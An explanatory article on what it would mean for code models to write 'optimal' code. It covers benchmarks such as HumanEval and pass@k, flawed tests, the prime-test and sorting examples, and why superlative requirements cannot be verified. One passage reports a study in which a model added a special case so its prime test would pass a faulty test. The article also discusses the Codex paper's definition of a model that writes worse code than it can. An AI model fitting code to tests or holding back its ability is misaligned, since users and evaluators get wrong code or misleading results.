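# Optimality as a requirement for generated code

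## Correct code, fast code and the demand for the best code

Program optimisation means making a program use fewer computing resources without changing what it computes. Programmers do some of it by hand, and compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, do some of it automatically. A growing share of code now comes from code models, which are language models that write programs from existing code or a description in ordinary language. Most evaluations of these models concern correctness, meaning whether a program gives the required output on every permitted input. Some people also want the model to return the best program it could have returned, and by "best" they usually mean the fastest.

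### How a code model produces a program

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the program is complete. The finished program is one sample. A second run on the same prompt can produce a different program, and even a short function has an enormous number of possible versions.

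Engineers can adjust how varied a model's samples are with a setting called temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced Codex, the OpenAI model behind the early versions of GitHub's programming assistant Copilot. For one mid-sized version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 when they drew a single sample per problem and 0.8 when they drew a hundred, since variety helps when only one sample has to be right.

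Sampling tokens does not measure how fast the finished program will run. Codex learned to predict the next token in 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, so it is likely to produce a slow way of writing something if that way is common in those files. Later training methods can reward speed, but the output is still sampled from a distribution. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) also lists features of the prompt that heavily affected whether Codex produced "optimal or correct solutions", including the surrounding code, function and variable names, existing comments and prompt length.

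### Unit tests and pass@k

Two programs can look nothing alike and still compute the same thing, so comparing the text of a generated program with a reference solution is a poor check. Evaluators instead run the program on unit tests, each of which supplies an input and compares the output with the expected one. Chen and colleagues built one such benchmark, HumanEval, from 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A generated program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem.

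The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples passes the tests. Chen and colleagues estimated it by drawing 200 samples per problem, counting the ones that passed, and calculating the chance that a random k of the 200 would include at least one passing sample. If 2 of the 200 pass, pass@1 is 1%, but pass@100 is about 75%. Across HumanEval, the largest Codex model scored 28.8% with one sample and about 72% with a hundred.

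Current benchmarks set larger tasks but still judge code by whether it passes tests. SWE-Bench Pro, for example, uses feature changes from real software projects. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, a model's solution must pass new tests for the feature without breaking what already worked. Leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

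Tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of problems that models often failed in that older benchmark. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI later withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro too, after concluding in a review that roughly 30% of its tasks were broken. Even the sound tests in these benchmarks reveal little about a program's speed, unless it is so slow that it hits a time limit.

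### The same answers at very different cost

Problem 31 in OpenAI's *HumanEval* shows the difference between correct code and fast code. The short task is to write a function that returns true for primes and false for everything else. A whole number n greater than 1 is prime if no whole number from 2 to n − 1 divides it. The benchmark's own solution tries each whole number from 2 to n − 2 in turn and stops at the first that divides n.

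A better program stops at √n. If n is the product of two smaller numbers, they cannot both be larger than √n, because their product would then be larger than n. So every composite n has a divisor between 2 and √n, and the program need not search further. Anthropic's *How to find prime numbers in Python* (2025), a guide whose code the company's model Claude wrote, includes a version that tries even fewer divisors. After 2 and 3, it tries only the neighbours of multiples of six (5, 7, 11, 13 and so on), since all other numbers are divisible by 2 or 3.

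The table counts the divisions that each program makes.

| Input | Divisors up to n − 2 | Divisors up to √n | 2, 3 and neighbours of multiples of six, up to √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 (prime) | 98 | 9 | 4 |
| 13,441 (prime) | 13,438 | 114 | 40 |
| 255,379 (19 × 13,441) | 18 | 18 | 8 |
| 1,000,003 (prime) | 1,000,000 | 999 | 334 |
| 1,000,000,000,039 (prime) | 1,000,000,000,036 | 999,999 | 333,334 |

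HumanEval has thirteen tests for this problem, and the largest prime among them is 13,441. An ordinary computer does 13,438 divisions in about a millisecond, so all three programs pass with no noticeable difference in speed. The largest test input, 255,379, does not separate the first two programs either, because both stop at 19. For the last number in the table, at ten million divisions a second, the program that searches up to n − 2 takes about 28 hours, and the one that stops at √n takes a tenth of a second.

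Running time is how long a program takes on a particular input and a particular machine. Asymptotic complexity describes how the number of steps grows as the input grows, regardless of the machine and ignoring constant factors. The first program is O(n), where n is the number being tested, so a prime a hundred times larger takes a hundred times as many steps. The second is O(√n), so the same increase takes only ten times as many. The third makes about a third as many divisions as the second, but it is also O(√n) because the notation ignores constant factors.

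A reference solution is the program against which an evaluator compares a generated program's resource use. When a model rewrites existing code, the original program serves as the reference. Speedup is the reference's running time divided by the new program's, so a speedup of 2 means the new program takes half the time. If every division takes equally long and HumanEval's own answer is the reference, stopping at √n gives a speedup of 118 on 13,441, 1,001 on 1,000,003, and exactly 1 on 255,379. Large speedups are easy to get against this reference because it is the slowest program in the table.

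Code models write both slow and fast versions of correct programs. In one problem from *On Evaluating the Efficiency of Source Code Generated by LLMs* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which involves finding the largest prime in a list, GPT-3.5's program stopped checking divisors at √n, while Code Llama 34B's checked all the way up. Both programs were correct. The models that solved the most problems also didn't write the fastest code. GPT-4 solved 98.2% of HumanEval's problems within ten samples and GPT-3.5 solved 87.2%, yet on the 70 problems that every model in the study solved, GPT-3.5's programs were slightly faster on average. Those models are old, and their ranking is weak evidence about current ones. But a single newer model can also write both versions. Claude wrote the slow loop and the fast one for Anthropic's guide, which recommends the slow one for teaching.

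Programming contests set time limits to reject slow programs. Chen and colleagues used a three-second limit when they tested Codex on APPS, a collection of contest and interview problems. With 1,000 samples per problem, Codex solved 3.7% of the interview-level problems. The figure rose to 7.9% when they also counted programs that timed out on some test but gave no wrong answers. A time limit catches programs that are far too slow for the chosen inputs, but it doesn't distinguish between those that finish in time.

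A fast program is useless if its answers are wrong, and weak tests can miss the errors. For example, a function using a simple form of the Fermat test returns true for n exactly when 2 to the power n − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by n. With repeated squaring, it handles 13,441 in about fourteen steps, well under the 40 divisions of the best program in the table. It passes all thirteen of HumanEval's tests, but it wrongly accepts 341, which is 11 × 31, as prime and rejects 2. In *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) cite the Fermat test as a reason to check correctness with much stronger inputs before timing anything. When they wrote such inputs for 142 of HumanEval's problems, they found that 11 of the benchmark's own reference solutions were wrong and 34 exceeded the time limit.

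A model can also fit its program to a faulty test. *COBALT* (2026), a study of code generation over several attempts, gives an example in which the altered test expected 0 to count as prime. The model added a line that returned true for 0 to an otherwise conventional prime test. In larger projects, too, a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code, as *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) reports from a manual inspection of 212 model-written changes to open-source software. In practice, evaluators treat a program that passes its tests as correct, so weaknesses in the tests also weaken any claim about the program's speed.

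### Where the demand for the best code comes from

Part of the demand comes from how companies have described their products. In 2022 GitHub wrote that Copilot's purpose was to produce "the best code possible" from whatever context was available to it. The company also warned that Copilot did not test its suggestions and that the code might not work. The research paper *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer* (2022) assessed "code optimality" among other qualities, and its tasks included sorting algorithms.

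The most careful statement of the demand for the best code is in the Codex paper's discussion of alignment, the degree to which an AI system's behaviour accords with its user's intentions. Chen and colleagues wrote that a fully aligned code model would "always write the best code it was capable of", would not deliberately introduce bugs and would follow instructions. They distinguished misalignment from incompetence, informally describing a system as misaligned if it could do a task that people want it to do but does something else, and as incompetent if it cannot do the task.

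They then gave a version that an experimenter could apply. A model is intent misaligned if it produces output B in a case where the user would prefer output A, and two further conditions hold:

- the model is capable of producing A instead;
- the model is capable of telling situations in which the user wants A from situations in which the user wants B.

"Capable" here includes latent ability. A model counts as capable of a task if someone could get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, or by further training on far less data than the original training used. It also counts if it can do another task that requires this one. Chen and colleagues offered these as sufficient conditions and acknowledged that the definition had problems.

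Suppose that a programmer building a production service asks for a prime test and gets the slow loop, but would prefer the version that stops at √n. The first condition holds if the model can write the faster version. The second holds if the model can tell this request apart from that of a teacher who wants code that mirrors the definition of a prime, for whom the slow loop is a reasonable answer. If both conditions hold, the slow loop is a case of misalignment. If no prompt and no modest amount of training would ever get the faster version out of the model, the identical loop is only a sign of limited ability, so the two cases cannot be told apart by reading the code.

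Chen and colleagues tested their definition on bugs, not speed, by checking whether Codex wrote worse code when the prompt contained buggy examples. Applying the definition to speed goes beyond what they tested, but it is a natural extension, since users generally prefer a fast program to a slow one that does the same job.

People sometimes ask for the most optimised of all possible suggestions. Read literally, "all possible suggestions" includes every correct program, even those that no person or model has thought of yet. OpenAI's sentence and GitHub's are both weaker than this. Chen and colleagues compared a model's output with what the same model could have written, and GitHub's promise depended on the context Copilot had.

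### Checking one program and checking its rivals

An evaluator needs only a program, its tests and a computer to check whether the program passes. For HumanEval's prime function, the check takes thirteen comparisons, and nothing anyone else writes later changes the result.

A correct program is the best in a candidate set, the collection of programs under comparison, if no other correct program in the set is faster. Finding many slower programs does not prove that a program is the best, because a single faster one among those not yet checked would disprove it.

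HumanEval's reference solution needs 13,438 divisions to test whether 13,441 is prime, the √n version needs 114, and another version needs 40. A program that stores the primes up to 113 in advance needs only 30, but uses a little more memory. Someone who had seen only the reference solution could easily take the √n version for the best possible, and running the 40-division program on more inputs would never have revealed that the 30-division program existed. For very large numbers, the Miller–Rabin test, which also appears in Anthropic's guide, abandons trial division and takes far less computation. It has a small chance of accepting a composite number as prime, so one has to decide whether it counts as correct.

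The narrower demand for the best program that a given model could have written has the same problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^235 possible texts of just 50 tokens. Most of them are not programs, and the model gives nearly all of them a negligible probability, but far too many remain to run them all. An evaluator who times a hundred samples learns which of them is fastest, but not whether the model could have written a faster one.

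## What "most optimised" leaves unstated

A person who asks for the most optimised program wants the one that costs least to run. As a formula, a correct program p is optimal if

cost(p, W, M) ≤ cost(q, W, M) for every correct program q in S.

The cost measure is whatever the person wants to keep small, such as running time, peak memory, energy or a count of operations. W is the workload, the inputs used for the measurement. M is the machine, and S is the set of candidates, including p. A request for "the most optimised code" usually specifies none of the four, and different choices make different programs optimal.

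Suppose the task is to report whether any number appears twice in a list. One program stores each number in a hash table, a data structure that allows a quick check for whether a number is already there. Another sorts the list and compares neighbours. A third compares every pair of numbers. A parallel version of the sorting program divides the work among eight processor cores. The table gives invented figures for the resources these programs use. The top row is the starting point, and each row below it changes one of the four choices.

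| What changes | Hash table | Sorting | All pairs | Parallel sorting | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: running time, a million different numbers, a desktop computer | 50 ms | 80 ms | 250 s | not in S | Hash table |
| Cost measure: peak memory | 40 MB | 12 MB | 8 MB | not in S | All pairs |
| Workload: ten different numbers | 400 ns | 150 ns | 30 ns | not in S | All pairs |
| Machine: a small board with 32 MB of memory | 9 s | 1.2 s | 3,750 s | not in S | Sorting |
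| Candidate set: parallel sorting added | 50 ms | 80 ms | 250 s | 20 ms | Parallel sorting |

The all-pairs program makes about 500 billion comparisons on a million numbers. On ten numbers it makes only 45, and it is the fastest option because it needs no setup. The hash table does not fit in the small board's memory, so the board keeps moving parts of it to and from slow storage.

### Time, memory and energy

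The fastest program usually uses the least energy too, because a processor that finishes sooner has less time to consume power, but there are many exceptions. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) measured speed and energy use for programs by 13 language models, comparing only programs that solved the same problem in the same programming language. The fastest program also used the least energy in 64% of the problem-language pairs from LeetCode, a website of short programming exercises, and in 80% of the pairs from a set of ten longer, self-contained programs. In the remaining pairs, the best choice would have depended on whether the user wanted speed or low energy use.

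Energy is power multiplied by time, so a faster program can use more energy if it draws more power. Average power was between 13.1 and 16 watts for 90% of the LeetCode solutions. At those extremes, a program that runs for 10 seconds at 16 watts uses 160 joules, while one that runs for 12 seconds at 13.1 watts uses about 157. Because this range is narrow, many of the LeetCode disagreements were probably between programs of similar speed. Among the longer programs, the fastest often drew more power, for example because it used both of the processor's cores. Overall, the models that wrote faster code also tended to write code that used less energy. Running time is therefore a better guide to which model generally writes energy-efficient code than to which program uses the least energy for a given task.

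Memory use also has more than one measure. Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Opt*, recorded both the peak and a time-weighted average. If m(t) is the memory in use at time t, m₀ is the baseline level and T is the length of the run, the average is

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ max(0, m(t) − m₀) dt.

A program that holds 100 MB of memory above the baseline for one second and 10 MB for the next nine has a peak of 100 MB and an average of 19 MB. One that holds 40 MB for all ten seconds has a lower peak but a higher average. The peak matters more if the machine might run out of memory, and the average matters more if many programs share the machine.

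Sarıkayak and colleagues applied these measures to 102 optimisations that expert programmers had made to widely used Python libraries. They found a reliable improvement in running time in 93.1% of cases, in peak memory in 70.6% and in time-weighted memory in 55.9%.

### Pareto dominance

One program Pareto-dominates another if it is no worse on any performance measure and better on at least one. A dominated program can be ruled out without deciding which measure matters more. The example below compares the earlier hash-table and sorting programs with an invented third program that stores the numbers in a search tree.

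| Program | Running time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Hash table | 50 ms | 40 MB |
| Sorting | 80 ms | 12 MB |
| Search tree | 150 ms | 48 MB |

The search-tree program is slower and uses more memory than the other two, so both dominate it. The hash-table program is faster than the sorting program but uses more memory, so neither dominates the other.

Calling one of them the best requires deciding how many milliseconds a megabyte is worth. If w is that number, each program's score is its time in milliseconds plus w times its memory in megabytes, and the lowest score is best. The hash-table program scores 50 + 40w and the sorting program scores 80 + 12w, so they tie when w is about 1.07. The hash-table program is better when w is 0.5, scoring 70 against 86, and the sorting program is better when w is 2, scoring 104 against 130. The search-tree program is not the best at any weight. A fixed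 limit can also settle the choice, since only the sorting program fits if 20 MB is available.

Rua and colleagues avoided a single combined score because, they noted, a cloud service may need quick responses, a mobile device may need low energy use, and a container (a packaged program with its own share of a machine) may need low peak memory. They instead compared the models by dominance, which needs no weights. But an undominated program can still be a poor choice for nearly everyone. The all-pairs program takes 250 seconds on a million numbers, yet none of the alternatives dominates it, because it uses the least memory.

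### Inputs and machines

A program's resource use varies from one input to the next, so the evaluator also has to decide how to summarise it. The worst-case figure is the highest resource use on any permitted input of a given size. The average-case figure is the mean over a stated probability distribution, for example one in which every order of the list is equally likely. The typical-use figure is the resource use on the inputs people actually give the program, which may be distributed very differently.

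Suppose users send the duplicate checker a thousand lists, of which 999 contain ten numbers and one contains a million. On the desktop computer in the table, the all-pairs program is about 13 times as fast as the hash-table program on the 999 short lists. But it takes about 250 seconds to process all thousand lists, about 5,000 times as long as the hash-table program, which takes about 50 milliseconds.

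The order of the numbers matters as well as how many there are. If the first two numbers in a list are the same, the hash-table and all-pairs programs can stop at once, while the sorting program still has to sort the whole list. Tratt's *Four Kinds of Optimisation* (2023) similarly compares two simple sorting methods. On a thousand random numbers, selection sort took about a third as long as bubble sort, but on a list already in order, bubble sort is much faster. Tratt has often seen people confuse the best, average and worst cases, and generally chooses algorithms with the worst case in mind.

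A fixed, known list of inputs causes a further problem when S contains every correct program. For HumanEval's prime-number problem, a program could look up stored answers for the thirteen test inputs and search for divisors up to √n for any other input. That program is correct on every input, and for the input 13,441 it replaces 114 divisions with one lookup. If the evaluator times programs on those thirteen inputs, the formula favours code written around the test. An evaluator can prevent this by choosing the inputs after the program is finished.

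The machine in the formula includes the software that runs the program. Tratt found that the same bubble sort ran four times as fast under PyPy as under CPython, the standard implementation of Python. Hardware can also change how programs rank. Parallel sorting beats sequential sorting on an eight-core desktop, but on a single core it would do the extra work of dividing up the list for no gain. Rua and colleagues measured everything on one computer with a two-core processor, and they caution that their rankings may hold only for comparable hardware.

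### Every correct program, or every program the model could write

The candidate set S is commonly read in two ways, which call for different evidence. If S contains all correct programs, anyone claiming that p is optimal needs a lower bound (a proved minimum that no program of a stated kind can beat) and must show that p reaches it.

Even "all correct programs" needs rules about which programs count. One of the Python programs that Rua and colleagues collected, a simulation of orbiting bodies, compiled code in the faster language C to do the work and ran 64 times as fast as the next fastest solution. The researchers left it out of the rankings because it did not do the work in Python, but a user who only wanted the results quickly might have preferred it.

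If S contains only the programs that a particular model could have produced, a faster program by a human expert refutes the claim only if the model could have produced it too. The word "could" is vague here. When software samples from a model's full probability distribution, almost any program within the model's length limit has some chance of appearing, so S is nearly as large as the set of all correct programs up to that length.

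A usable version of the requirement needs a cut-off for which programs count as ones the model can produce. An evaluator might count only those that appear at least once in a thousand samples on average, given certain prompts and a certain temperature. Repeated sampling can then provide evidence that a faster program is too rare to count, though not that the model could never produce it. The choice of prompts also affects which programs count. Chen and colleagues' definition of capability is looser because it also includes what the model would produce with a reworded prompt or a little further training.

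A program that is optimal among all correct programs is also optimal among those its model could write, but the reverse does not hold. For example, checking for divisors up to √n might be the best prime test a weak model can write, even though better ones exist.

### Superlatives in requirements

Requirements engineers, who write down what a system must do in a form that someone can later check, had trouble with words like "best" and "fastest" long before code models existed. *Natural Language Requirements Testability Measurement Based on Requirement Smells* (2024) defines superlatives as adjectives that express a relation between the system and "all other systems". Comparatives relate it to specific other systems or to an earlier situation. "Most optimised" is a superlative, while "twice as fast as the current version" is a comparative. The paper lists both as warning signs, but a tester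 can at least check the comparative by running the current version.

The main international standard for requirements, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, sets criteria for their wording. Femmer and colleagues (2016), in *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells*, turned the criteria in the 2011 edition into automatic checks, including one for superlatives. They quote the standard's warning that requirements that break the criteria are "often difficult or even impossible to verify" or open to several interpretations. The 2011 edition's replacement, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), still has a clause on requirement language.

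NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for engineers, includes "fast", "maximize", "minimize" and other words ending in "ize" among its examples of unverifiable terms. That would cover "optimize". The checklist also has engineers ask whether there is a way to measure that a system has met the requirement.

The *Guide to Writing Requirements* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), rejects "shall use minimum power" and suggests a limit of 50 watts of mains power instead. It also cites a real request from a marketing department for an engine with emissions at least 5% below those of the competition two years later. INCOSE calls this a "completely unmeasurable end state", because the engineers cannot test against engines that do not exist yet. A demand for the best of all possible programs has the same defect.

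INCOSE also advises against words such as "all" and "every", arguing that verifying them would take an infinite number of checks. The formula for optimality refers to "every correct program q". The objection is a little too strong for mathematics, where a single proof can cover infinitely many cases, but it holds whenever the only evidence is a set of test runs.

Superlatives can still be useful. INCOSE accepts "class-leading comfort" as a statement of what an aircraft company wants, provided that developers then turn it into measurable quantities such as seat dimensions and leg length. Femmer and colleagues likewise treat a superlative as a sign of a possible defect, which a reviewer has to judge in context. "Make this as fast as you can" may be a good instruction to a programmer or a code model, but it doesn't work as a pass-or-fail test of the result.

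A testable substitute might be "sorts a million records in under 200 ms on machine M". This specifies the measure (running time), the workload and the machine, and it sets a fixed limit instead of requiring a comparison with every other candidate program. A tester can run the program and check whether it finishes in under 200 ms.

To test the sentence, the tester still needs to know how large the records are, what order they start in, which compiler to use and how many runs must meet the limit. A fuller version might require the program to sort each of twenty supplied files of a million 100-byte records in under 200 ms, in at least 99 of 100 runs, using no more than 500 MB of memory. The memory limit removes the need to weight time against memory.

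Unlike "most optimised", a threshold gives no reason to improve a program that already passes, so one that takes 199 ms is as acceptable as one that takes 20 ms. Someone also has to choose the number, and a poor choice can make the requirement trivial or impossible to meet. INCOSE suggests asking whether one would still buy the product if its performance were slightly worse. If so, the limit can be looser.

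### The case for stopping early

Some programmers and theorists doubt that the optimum is worth seeking at all. The best-known expression of this doubt is by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote in a 1974 article, "Structured Programming with go to Statements", that "premature optimization is the root of all evil". Knuth was criticising programmers who spend time speeding up parts of a program that hardly affect its total running time and make the code harder to debug and maintain. If a function accounts for 2% of the running time, even making it instantaneous saves only 2%.

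Knuth advised programmers to measure a program first and then work on the parts that matter. He told them to ignore small efficiencies about 97% of the time and to take their opportunities in the critical 3%. The same article defended improvements of as little as 12% when they are easy to obtain. People often leave out this context when they quote Knuth's sentence "premature optimization is the root of all evil" as a case against optimisation in general.

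In the 1950s Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations make decisions, observed that people rarely have the information or computing power to compare every option. Instead, they set a level that would satisfy them and take an option that reaches it, which Simon called satisficing. If that level is a limit of 200 ms, the search can end once a program meets it, even if nobody knows how far the program is from the optimum.

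An example of Tratt's shows how quickly a complete comparison becomes impossible. A compiler has 30 optimisation passes, and its developer wants to find the best order in which to run them. There are about 2.7 × 10³² possible orders, and testing them all at one second each would take about 8 × 10²⁴ years. The practical alternative is local search, in which software starts with one order, changes it slightly, times the result, keeps the better of the two and repeats until time runs out or no change helps. This often finds a much better order but doesn't guarantee the best one.

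Making code faster can also make it worse in other ways. *CodeUltraFeedback* (Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to grade generated code, and treated efficiency, readability and coding style as separate preferences. A program can do well on one and badly on another, and whoever has to fix it later may care most about readability. Tratt adds that new implementations of faster algorithms are often slightly incorrect, and recommends the least complex change that gives the required speed.

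However, small savings add up when a program runs often enough. A change that saves 10 ms each time a function runs will save less than four seconds a year if the function runs once a day. If the function runs 100,000 times a second across a company's servers, the same change saves 1,000 seconds of processor time every second, which frees 1,000 processor cores. Savings that large could cover the cost of months of a programmer's work.

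Code models may make this reply more important. Rua and colleagues cite Google's reports that the AI-generated share of its new code rose from more than 25% in late 2024 to 75% in 2026. If models tend to produce slow code for a task, the same waste can appear in many programs. Sarıkayak and colleagues call the accumulated waste from such code "performance debt", but they did not measure it across the software that companies run.

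Scale is a good reason to keep improving a program, but it does not require finding the optimum. In the example of the busy function, saving a further 0.1 ms would free another ten cores, and saving 0.001 ms would free a tenth of a core. The company can stop when finding the next saving would cost more than the saving is worth, which may be long before anyone knows the fastest possible program.

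## Quicksort, bubble sort and the choice of algorithm

Changing the algorithm, the method a program uses to get its answer, can save far more time than tuning the code. Sorting is the standard example, and textbooks often contrast quicksort, which is fast, with bubble sort, which is slow. Both compare items two at a time, so the number of comparisons is a convenient measure of their work that does not depend on the machine.

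### Counting the comparisons

Bubble sort goes through a list from left to right, compares each item with the next and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. On the list 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, the first pass makes four comparisons and carries the 5 to the end, leaving 3, 1, 4, 2, 5. The second pass can ignore the 5, so it makes three comparisons, and the last two passes make two and one. The total is 10. For n items, the total is

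(n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2,

which is 499,500 for a list of 1,000.

Quicksort, invented by Tony Hoare, picks one item as the pivot and compares every other item with it. Smaller items go before the pivot and larger ones after it, and quicksort then sorts each part the same way. With 3 as the pivot, the example list splits into (1, 2) and (5, 4) after four comparisons. Each part needs one more comparison, for a total of six. Quicksort saves comparisons because it never has to compare items on opposite sides of the pivot, such as 1 and 5.

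The same idea gives the average for a list of any length. Suppose all the items are different, and take the ones that will end up in positions i and j, with i before j. Quicksort compares them only if one of the two becomes a pivot before any item that belongs between them, since a pivot from between them would send them to different parts. There are j − i + 1 items from position i to position j, and with random pivots each is equally likely to be picked first. The probability of a comparison is therefore 2/(j − i + 1). Adding this up over all pairs gives an average of

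2(n + 1)Hₙ − 4n, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

*The number of bit comparisons used by Quicksort* (2012) gives the same formula. For 1,000 items, Hₙ is about 7.485, so Quicksort makes about 10,986 comparisons on average, roughly 1/45 of bubble sort's total.

Individual runs stay fairly close to that average. The formula in *Variance of the number of Comparisons of Randomised Quicksort* (2010) gives a standard deviation of about 640 comparisons for 1,000 items, so at least three quarters of runs fall within 1,280 comparisons of the average. According to *A Detailed Analysis of Quicksort Running Time* (2019), the relative spread shrinks slowly as lists get longer.

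To sort a million items, bubble sort makes about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons and quicksort about 2.5 × 10⁷. At ten million comparisons a second, bubble sort takes about 14 hours and quicksort about two and a half seconds.

### Sorted lists reverse the result

A common version of bubble sort stops after a pass with no swaps. If a list of 1,000 items is already in order, it stops after one pass of 999 comparisons.

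A simple quicksort that always takes the first item as the pivot does very badly on the same list. The first item is the smallest, so the other 999 all go to one side, and the same happens with each later pivot. The total is 999 + 998 + … + 1 = 499,500 comparisons, 500 times bubble sort's 999. Choosing pivots at random brings quicksort's average back to 10,986 whatever the starting order, but that is still 11 times bubble sort's total.

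Sorted and nearly sorted lists are common in practice, for example when a program adds a few new records to a list it sorted earlier. But a single misplaced item can remove bubble sort's advantage. OpenDSA's *Optimizing Sort Algorithms with Code Tuning*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the example of a sorted list whose smallest item has moved to the end. Each pass moves that item only one place to the left, so the early exit saves nothing.

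Insertion sort works much better on such lists. It takes each item in turn and moves it left past any larger items until it reaches its place. The table gives the number of comparisons for 1,000 different items. The quicksort figures are for a version that keeps the items in each part in their existing order.

| Program | Random order (average) | Already sorted | Sorted, then smallest item moved to the end |
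|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort, no early exit | 499,500 | 499,500 | 499,500 |
| Bubble sort, early exit | slightly under 499,500 | 999 | 499,500 |
| Insertion sort | about 250,700 | 999 | 1,997 |
| Quicksort, first item as pivot | about 10,986 | 499,500 | 498,502 |
| Quicksort, random pivot | about 10,986 | about 10,986 | about 10,986 |

Any sorting program can match bubble sort's 999 comparisons on a sorted list by first checking whether the list is already in order. On random data, this check takes fewer than two comparisons on average because it can stop at the first pair in the wrong order, so OpenDSA seems too harsh in calling it a waste of time. A better objection is that the check doesn't help if even one item is out of place.

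### Why library sorts combine algorithms

Quicksort has little or no advantage on very short lists. For five items in random order, it averages 7.4 comparisons and insertion sort 7.7. But quicksort also has to choose pivots, call itself and keep track of the parts, which takes more time than it saves by making 0.3 fewer comparisons.

Speed on short lists matters even when the original list is long, because quicksort splits a long list into hundreds or thousands of small parts. Library sorts therefore often switch to insertion sort for these parts. The GNU C++ library, for example, stops splitting at 16 items. It also switches to heapsort if the splits become too lopsided, which prevents the severe slowdown that quicksort can suffer on sorted lists.

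Searching has a similar crossover. Binary search repeatedly halves a sorted list, while linear search checks the items one by one. *Four Kinds of Optimisation* reports that, in Tratt's experience, binary search only becomes faster when the list has about 8 to 12 items.

Python's built-in sort, which is based on timsort, is also a hybrid. It finds stretches of the list that are already in order, lengthens the short ones with insertion sort and then merges them. On a sorted list of 1,000 items, it finds a single stretch and stops after 999 comparisons. On random lists, the number of comparisons grows at about the same rate as quicksort's.

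The built-in sort is usually faster than a quicksort written in Python, mainly because CPython's built-in sort is compiled C code, while the interpreter has to work through a handwritten quicksort step by step. OpenDSA found that Python took over 100 times as long as compiled Java to run the same sorting program. A code model asked for the fastest way to sort a list in Python should therefore usually write a single call to the built-in function rather than a textbook quicksort, which is a good algorithm but would probably run more slowly.

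### Stability and memory

A sort is stable if items that count as equal stay in their original order. If a shop sorts its orders by date and then by customer, a stable sort leaves each customer's orders in date order, while an unstable one may scramble them. Python's built-in sort is stable, and so is bubble sort if it swaps two items only when the first is strictly larger. The usual form of quicksort, which rearranges the list in place, is not stable. If the task requires stability, this quicksort is incorrect, however fast it is. Tests on lists of plain numbers would not reveal the problem, because two equal numbers look the same in either order.

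Memory limits can also affect the choice of algorithm. Bubble sort needs only a small, fixed amount of extra memory, which Tratt calls an often-forgotten advantage. An in-place quicksort needs a little more, to keep track of the parts it has yet to sort. Timsort may need temporary space for up to half the list. Selection sort also needs only a fixed amount and was faster than bubble sort on Tratt's random numbers, so a shortage of memory doesn't by itself require bubble sort.

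### What asymptotic complexity can decide

Bubble sort is O(n²), and quicksort is O(n log n) on average, which is the slowest growth possible for a sort that relies only on comparisons. Asymptotic complexity can settle the choice between them when the lists are long and in random order. Bubble sort makes about 45 times as many comparisons as quicksort for 1,000 items and about 20,000 times as many for a million, so quicksort is eventually faster despite any constant-factor overhead.

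For example, Tratt rewrote a Python bubble sort in Rust, a compiled language, and it ran about 60 times as fast. If every comparison took 60 times as long in Python as in Rust and nothing else took any time, a Python quicksort would overtake a Rust bubble sort at about 1,400 items. For a million items, the quicksort would be more than 300 times as fast.

On short lists, the constant factors that O notation leaves out can determine which algorithm is faster, as they do for quicksort and insertion sort on five items. An algorithm's bound also depends on which inputs are considered. Quicksort's worst case is O(n²), the same as bubble sort's, so ranking by worst case alone would make them equal.

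Complexity doesn't distinguish between two programs in the same class either. One version of insertion sort swaps each item leftwards, with three assignments per step, while another holds the item aside and shifts the larger items right, with one assignment per step. Both are O(n²), but OpenDSA found that shifting was always a big improvement. The effects of other changes depended on the language. Selection sort generally beat bubble sort, but not in Python. Recording where the last swap happened lets bubble sort skip some comparisons, but in some languages the record-keeping took more time than it saved on random lists.

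### Copilot and "code optimality"

In 2022, *GitHub Copilot AI pair programmer* tested whether Copilot could produce optimal code for classic algorithms. The researchers described 21 tasks from a standard textbook to Copilot, including eight sorting algorithms and several operations on trees and graphs. They asked for each one three times, with up to ten suggestions each time, and repeated the trial 30 days later. A task scored yes rather than no for "code optimality" if at least one correct suggestion in the trial had optimal time complexity.

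No program can work out the complexity of every other program, so two of the researchers checked by hand whether the suggestions were optimal, comparing them against a reference solution. In the first trial, Copilot produced at least one correct program for 18 tasks, and 17 of those tasks passed the optimality check. In the second trial, it did so for only 11 tasks, and nine passed. Copilot solved seven of the eight sorting tasks in the first trial and four in the second, and all of these passed.

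The perfect record on sorting means very little because a suggestion counted as correct only if it used the algorithm described in the prompt. A correct bubble sort has quadratic complexity, so it matched the quadratic reference. The researchers acknowledged that algorithms such as bubble sort and heapsort have no implementation other than the "optimal" one. For a bubble sort prompt, a call to Python's built-in sort would have been much faster but would have counted as incorrect.

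One quicksort in the study takes the first item as its pivot and builds new lists of smaller and larger items. The researchers said it used the correct divide-and-conquer method, but on a sorted list of a few thousand numbers, it would exceed Python's default limit of about 1,000 nested calls and stop with an error.

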